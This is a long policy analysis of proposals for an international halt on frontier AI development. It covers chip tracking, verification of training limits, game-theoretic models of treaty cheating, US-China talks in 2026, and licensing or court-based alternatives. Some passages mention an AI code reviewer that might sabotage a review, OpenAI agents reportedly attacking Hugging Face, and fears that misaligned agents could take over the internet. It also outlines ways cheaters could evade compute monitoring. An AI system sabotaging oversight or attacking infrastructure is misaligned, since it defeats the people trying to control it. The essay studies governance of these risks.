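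Delay matters because a small cluster can exceed the computing limit within months. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would pass it in 117 days, about two weeks after inspectors were due to register them. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99 percent of the lower number, the remaining 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run every 12 days if gathered in one place.

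In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) therefore stresses the absolute number of missing chips rather than their share of the total. Rival governments would also have to convince each other that none were missing, which could mean letting foreigners into military data centers.

New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher guessed that about three factories make all the logic chips for AI, though he said this was hard to check. Inspectors could count the chips leaving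 each factory and follow them to a registered data center. China is building its own supply chain, which would add factories to watch. The draft would halt production at any factory inspectors could not monitor.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A halt that leaves existing models running requires inspectors to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, these groups process different data and constantly exchange the resulting changes to the model's weights, while groups that answer users' questions have little to exchange. The restriction would therefore make large training runs very slow but barely affect inference.

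Progress in distributed training, which spreads a run across distant sites, threatens this method. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on it. The same techniques would help someone link clusters that are each small enough to avoid inspection. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each would have cost about $50 million in 2025. If linking them did not slow them down, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids such links, and internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled cheater might disguise it.

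Inspectors could also require operators to declare every job, then rerun a sample elsewhere to check that the results match. A chip that reports its own work would be the most convenient solution, but it may belong to the government that wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Retrofitting old chips might take another year or two.

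Until then, a halt would rely mainly on inspectors and cameras, both of which are already used in nuclear oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. If those measures did not convince a rival, the remaining option would be to switch the chips off, which is easy to verify but would take away the AI services that a halt is supposed to preserve.

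### Detecting forbidden research

Research leaves fewer traces than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to detect or discourage restricted research. Eight target secret projects, twelve target known AI organizations, five target the use of registered chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Several verification methods could start immediately. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and offer asylum to them and their families. They could interview researchers and make employees from different departments sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. International inspectors could search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such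 searches, but no country has ever used it, so strong inspection rights in a treaty may do little in practice.

For known organizations, Scher favors having an AI system review their code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that all the code had been reviewed, and the AI system might be easy to fool or might sabotage the review. Inspectors could also check training runs on large registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. That would make it harder for a secret project to use those clusters to scale up its discoveries.

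Secret data centers are the main weakness of a compute limit. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone own 16 without inspection. Such an innovation took around 10^21 FLOP in total, which 16 H100s can perform in about 17.5 hours. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group would struggle to find out which of its discoveries would work at scale.

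### How fast would the limit weaken?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a hundredfold fall takes

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

After 4.2 years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, and its developer would need no approval. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 in the same period, and after 8.4 years its developer would need no approval either.

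The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, estimates how much capability extra compute alone provides, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the results range from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

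Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell sixteenfold or sixtyfold each year, depending only on how the levels are averaged, and the paper predicts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year.

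| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's highest average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

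These rates come from a period when developers were also using more compute every year, so they may overstate what would happen under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. Developers could not keep getting those extra gains under a compute limit. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a fall by a factor of only 2.2 a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, which would lengthen 4.2 years to 5.7. But the experiments behind that figure used at most 10^18 FLOP, so it extrapolates across at least a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

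Better training data may matter as much as better algorithms, and a compute limit would do less to stop improvements in data. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If a halt left strong models in use, developers who violated it could still use distillation.

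Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years to give the same protection. At the tenfold rate, this would take 14 months. Under the draft's timetable, single chips would never have to be registered. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such invention.

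MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress is proportional to effort, 10 percent of the effort would stretch the 4.2 years to 42. If progress depends on the square root of effort, because many researchers duplicate each other's work, the limit would last about 13 years. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the same calculations give 20 years and 6 years. So a halt lasting decades is plausible only if the research restrictions work well, and they would be the hardest part of the plan for inspectors to verify.

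### Gan's model of a pause

A growing stock of chips would also strain an agreement, even if methods did not improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a game between two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. Both agree to a 36-month pause in making AI more capable, while safety research and chip production continue. If either secretly resumes, the other must discover the cheating and restart its own program before it loses its strategic position.

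A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower makes 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as the gap closes. The larger stock of chips would cut the catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year of honest pausing and to 5.7 months after two, even though the gap between the countries' AI systems would not have changed.

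Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond;
- 2.5 if both pause;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does. Monitoring changes this because a cheater who is caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. If monitoring catches cheaters at an average rate of *m* per month, and the victim has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops paying when

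*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets the cost at 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race and will not spend more than that on monitoring, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

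| Case | What changes | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | Nothing | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | The follower does as much safety research as the leader, which cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent | 25.5 |
| Cheaper monitoring | Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Slower response | The victim needs a month to restart its program | 14.8 |
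| Faster chip growth | Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Expensive monitoring | Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Equal compute | The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

By 31.8 months, less of the pause remains than a cheater would need to catch up, so the game no longer applies, but this does not mean the pause has broken down. All the dates assume that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, however many chips it had. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and warns that the dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. The model is more useful for showing which factors matter, especially cheap monitoring and a quick response.

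Its standard of success is also low. At the start, monitoring that catches 32 percent of cheaters in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 percent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would pay for.

The results change again if a race is as dangerous as pause advocates fear. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has about an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught a cheater would then at first prefer to keep waiting rather than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation is the better choice only between months 6.1 and 10.4. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on the threat of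 a renewed race. MIRI's draft instead relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the facility, neither of which the game includes.

The assumption that compute doubles every six months fits recent data fairly well. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In November, it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, doubled about every five and a half months in the year to mid-2026, though it expects growth to slow (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*). The agent figure may be the better guide to a secret project that uses AI systems as researchers.

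For two equally capable countries, where a cheater wins by making a year's worth of full-speed progress, Gan finds that cooperating is better than cheating until month 12.4. With a nine-month doubling time, the same formula gives about month 17. Under MIRI's draft, the council could also cap chip production. If the stock of chips stopped growing, only better methods would continue to weaken the agreement.

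### Is it too late to limit only training?

A limit on training alone would still slow AI development, but by late 2026 it probably no longer meets MIRI's own standard for an adequate halt. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI can "substantially automate AI development itself", because after that point they would have to control the use of existing models too.

Whether AI has reached that point depends on the wording. By METR's account, AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic but still needed people for the most important advances in training, so "substantially automate" seems too strong. Barnett's standard is lower: he would count a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can "substantially aid" the development of a directly harmful one. If the next few generations of AI could be directly harmful, current models probably meet this standard, although Barnett's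 plan treats existing models as safe to run. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system has reached the threshold.

Controlling use is much harder than controlling training. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to examine what people ask models to do or ensure that chips run only approved models. AI companies already screen requests for uses such as weapons development. Scher thinks they could easily screen for AI research too, but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything. He compares chips that accept only approved models to copy protection on digital media, which has a poor record.

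Automated research would also make the limit weaken faster. Cotra's calculation from METR's headline figure implies that Anthropic's methods now improve about three times as fast as before. If a secret project could match that, the compute needed would fall 27-fold (3³) each year instead of threefold, and the 4.2 years would shrink to 1.4. Whistleblowers and interviews would help less, because a project staffed mostly by AI would have few people to report it or be interviewed.

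The best reason to think that a training limit would still hold is that AI researchers need experiments too. If the value of the most important discoveries is apparent only in large runs, monitored data centers would remain a bottleneck however many AI researchers a secret project had. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how severe this bottleneck is, and Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but the evidence shaky. If the bottleneck turned out to be weak, a government that relied on a training limit alone might not be able to stop a secret project from making progress.

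For now, a few companies hold the weights of the most capable models and run them mostly in large data centers. Inspectors could reach those sites first and monitor what the models do there. But Scher estimates that publicly available AI is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Once developers publish the weights of a model that can do AI research, anyone with a small cluster could run it, and inspectors would have to find these small clusters, which are the hardest to detect.

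## Could the United States and China agree to a halt in time?

Pause advocates argue that reports about dangerous AI will not lead to laws quickly enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. A treaty usually takes longer than a law, and a treaty to halt AI development would need the consent of the United States and China, the two governments competing hardest to lead in it. In late 2026 they were discussing AI risks with each other, but neither was asking for a halt.

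### How long have treaties taken?

The table covers five agreements that limited dangerous weapons or chemicals. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, the count starts with the first American draft.

| Agreement | Talks began | In force | Time | Foreign inspectors in the leading powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years | No |
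| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4.5 years | Not required |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years | No |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6.5 years | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | Yes |

If talks on a halt began in January 2027 and went as fast as those on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would take effect in early 2029. At the pace of the three nuclear treaties, it would take effect between mid-2031 and mid-2033, and at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 2044. The AI Futures Project's median date for its Automated Coder milestone is about mid-2028. If that is right, a halt treaty would take effect too late to prevent the milestone, even at the Montreal Protocol's pace.

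All five are also successes, which makes treaties look quicker than they are. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly because much of the work was already done. They had spent three years negotiating a general convention on the ozone layer, which they signed in 1985, and scientists reported the hole over Antarctica that year. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. It began with modest cuts, and governments agreed on a full phase-out only in 1990. AI also has few leading producers, and a treaty could deny chips to countries outside it. But chemical companies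 could develop substitutes to sell, while an AI company under a halt would have only its present models to sell.

Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly because they dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground nuclear tests. Talks had stalled for years over inspections to distinguish these tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Without the underground ban, the treaty needed no inspectors, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days that July. It took effect less than three months later, but both countries went on testing underground for decades.

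The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept because it mainly restricted other countries. A halt would restrict the United States and China most of all and put inspectors in their data centers. The closest precedents are therefore the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two slowest agreements in the table. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, so rivals can accept such monitoring. But the talks that led to the treaty had earlier broken down for more than a year.

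### What governments were saying in late 2026

AI was a main subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September. According to the summary accompanying Aguirre's statement, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents asked for stronger controls. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

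These calls show wide concern, but most were for pacing, testing and human control, which fall well short of a ban. The US government could also block any plan like MIRI's, and its president opposed even the milder proposals.

Later that week, Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans at everything. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI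 tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The two presidents describe the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Xi's statement is compatible with safety rules, but a government can favor human control and still want to develop AI as fast as possible.

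Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

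Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen. That day Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The Turkish report Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* gives the word as "globalist" rather than "robust". Either version rules out an internationally enforced halt. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's renewed call for human control.

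Bessent said the presidents did agree at the meeting that AI should not take major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so extending that principle to other military action took two years. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favored at least some minimal safeguards on AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

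### Chips, Congress and the public

While these talks went on, the United States tightened its chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced a rule to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Business Standard lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the countries where operators would need licenses. According to AsiaOne, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a license is the H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few while trying to develop their own.

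The chip export controls slow China, which gives American leaders a reason to think they can win and don't need to stop. They also push China to build its own chip factories, which inspectors would have to monitor. But MIRI's draft would normally let members sell AI chips only to each other, so China might join to get easier access to monitored chips.

Congress has been more interested in staying ahead of China than in stopping together with it. Allegations of Chinese espionage involving Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November, strengthened the position of members who wanted stricter export controls, according to Business Standard. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times. By December 3, lawmakers were considering such controls for the annual defense bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval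 to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, December 2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows that a halt has some support in Congress, but it has not become law. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. A president could make an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it.

American voters are closer to the advocates than their president is. In October, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Our World in Data, November 2026). These answers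 do not show support for a halt. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only stricter testing, and may change their mind on hearing that a treaty would put Chinese inspectors in American data centers. But the polls do suggest that the public would be receptive to a president who wanted to negotiate.

### Would either country gain by refusing?

Advocates answer that no country would want to win this race if its leaders understood it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else. It points out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders know they would not survive. It says people who expect countries to cheat are imagining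 leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of death. Some leaders might take that bet, but the page says those are not the real odds.

The argument makes sense if leaders accept its premise, but a leader who doesn't will see mostly drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to foreign inspectors and would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China has the opposite problem, because a halt would leave it in second place. Each government would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

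A simple model shows how belief and suspicion interact. The numbers are invented. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country and losing it costs 1. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0 on average, the same as a mutual halt. But if either country races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs both of them 20 instead. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is really keeping the halt. A country then does better by halting only if

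*t* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 20*p*.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe, as leaders see it | How confident they must be that the rival is keeping the halt |
|---|---|
| 2% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | Less than 1% |

Leaders who believe in the danger therefore need much less trust. A government that put the danger at 5 percent, the figure in the advocates' own example of a reckless leader, would need near-perfect inspections. At 10 percent, it would need only to believe there was about an even chance that the other side was honest. Gan's model of a pause keeps the value of cheating fixed and calculates how much monitoring a deal requires, but changing what leaders believe could matter just as much.

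The result also depends on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. If they consider a catastrophe only five times as bad as losing to their rival, a 10 percent risk will never persuade them to halt. But the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, a country has more reason to hold back even when it suspects cheating.

The advocates would pressure countries that remain unconvinced. The website argues that a leader who doubted the danger would still not defy an alliance of major powers ready to use force, and it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is much less convincing against China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on either could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The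 plan therefore depends on persuading those two, and the website acknowledges that "there is a question of whether world leaders will come to believe these facts."

### Could governments move faster than usual?

Advocates hope that a crisis would speed up negotiations. The best evidence comes from the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the next June and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later. In 2026, the United States announced an incident channel with China about nine weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack may not have caused that agreement, but the agreement shows that the two governments can act quickly on something small. However, the channel is a form of disclosure, so the advocates' objection to disclosure applies to it too. A warning does not give a government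 the power to stop the other country's project.

A crisis can also make agreement harder. If one country's AI attacked the other's power grid, the victim might treat the attack as deliberate and speed up its own program. And if the crisis was the loss of control that advocates fear, a treaty would come too late.

A prepared text would help if leaders changed their minds. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs partly to give governments a starting point for negotiations. This worked in 1963, when negotiators in Moscow could draw on a draft that the United States and Britain had presented a year earlier. But a draft saves little time on questions the parties would have to settle themselves, such as who may enter a military data center.

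Starting with small steps could save time too. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, which begins with shared information and contacts between senior officials. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI. A modest agreement can become strict within a few years, as the Montreal Protocol did, but its members had accepted the goal of reducing the chemicals from the start. The American and Chinese governments have not accepted the goal of slowing AI, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they had not even resolved their disputes over chips.

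The United States and China could begin a halt without waiting for other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In that time, they could offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and threaten sanctions against those that refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two superpowers can bring most of the world into an agreement, but that doing so takes time. China and France stayed out until 1992, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Although the world has so far survived a few extra nuclear powers, the advocates' theory implies that it might not survive even one country building superintelligence.

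### Is it too early for a ban?

Some critics object to the goal itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was very premature and that nobody yet had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has also argued that language models understand too little of the physical world to lead to human-level intelligence, and that reaching it will take different designs.

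If he is right, a halt now would give up useful technology to prevent something that nobody knows how to build. Negotiators might also write the wrong rules, since a limit on large training runs might not stop a new kind of AI that needed much less computing power. That is a serious objection to a permanent treaty with fixed limits, though MIRI's draft would let officials change them.

The events of 2026 have weakened LeCun's claim about timing. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that language models already speed up the development of their successors, and an AI could become dangerous by being very good at AI research without learning the way a cat does. He could still be right that these methods will reach a limit, which would give governments more time to negotiate a treaty but less reason to sign one soon. If the shortest forecasts are right, governments have a strong reason to sign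 but very little time to negotiate.

### Does the lack of time defeat the proposal?

The years in the treaty table include long periods when at least one side did not want a deal. Once both did, negotiations moved faster. President Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on June 10, 1963, and the test ban was in force four months later. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped making an INF agreement conditional on other arms disputes, and the treaty, which included inspections, took effect 15 months later. Both treaties drew on years of technical work, which AI negotiators mostly lack. Still, these cases suggest that political will is a bigger obstacle than the time it takes to negotiate.

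Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have that will and describe their text as a long-term goal. If a treaty took 15 months and superintelligence arrived in two years, Trump and Xi would both have to change their minds within about nine months, and nothing they said in Shenzhen makes that likely.

On very short timelines, a campaign for a treaty does not meet the advocates' own standard of adequacy, because the treaty will probably not exist in time. A halt might still work if governments adopted one. Advocates can fairly add that the same test counts against disclosure, which also has to lead to political action before it stops anything.

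Pursuing a halt can be worthwhile even if the chance of success is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 5 percent chance of being adopted in time and would remove 80 percent of the risk. Pursuing it would then remove 4 percent of the risk on average, the same as pursuing a national law that had a 40 percent chance of passing and would remove 10 percent of the risk. The shortage of time would be a good reason to reject the proposal only if the chance of agreement were close to zero, or if working for a treaty made more achievable measures less likely to pass.

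## Is a halt the only adequate response?

Disclosure rules give officials no way to stop a dangerous model, but a worldwide halt is only one way to give them that power. Governments could also license AI development, let courts suspend a model, or slow the whole industry. To establish that only a halt is adequate, pause advocates must show that each of these measures would probably fail and that a halt would do better, even after counting the harm it might cause.

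### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it trains or releases a powerful model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a medicine. In June, Amodei said AI rules should require rigorous testing and auditing, as the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs do (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). At the end of November he proposed something closer to licensing, in which government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. Officials could then block its release, or stop the company from training it or using it internally (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

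Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. But an official can refuse a license without knowing how to make a model safe. If developers must prove that their models are safe and none can, training stops in that country. Training would continue if regulators had to prove that a model is dangerous, because they couldn't do that either. MIRI's objection is therefore strong against a system that makes officials prove danger or accepts tests a model can recognize and pass, but weaker against one that refuses approval by default.

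### Blocking a model in court

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, would put the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft takes its thresholds for harm from California's law. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and that a court could initially suspend a model for 45 days.

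Critics said Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would need no license, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, is stricter about who may evaluate a model. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research.

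The requirement of imminent danger is the draft's main weakness as a defense against superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face caused little damage, and before it happened nobody could have shown a court that mass harm was near. The timing of the evaluations is also a problem. In September, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. At that pace, a model could become dangerous between evaluations.

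Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that officials could abuse a power to halt models, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June gives his concern about abuse some basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and argues that officials should take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. This seems the better rule for short suspensions, because no court can undo a catastrophe, while a company stopped by mistake loses some weeks of revenue and a prompt hearing limits the abuse.

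Anthropic promised to revise how the draft overrides state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for more than the draft contained. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

### A national law with a pause mechanism

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules on testing, independent audits, cybersecurity and incident reports, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026). Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, also wants the law to include a pause mechanism. The Next Web reports that he expected a law in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University,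 told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house.

A pause mechanism could take several forms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, offers four:

- **A temporary stop.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training new models.
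- **Fixed shares of compute.** At least 70 percent would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research that companies must publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. If a company disguised other research as safety work, its rivals could read the results.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to do AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.
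- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

Amodei has suggested a waiting period like the one in the third option. Anthropic has adopted one voluntarily, but it lasts 14 days, about a twentieth of nine months. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

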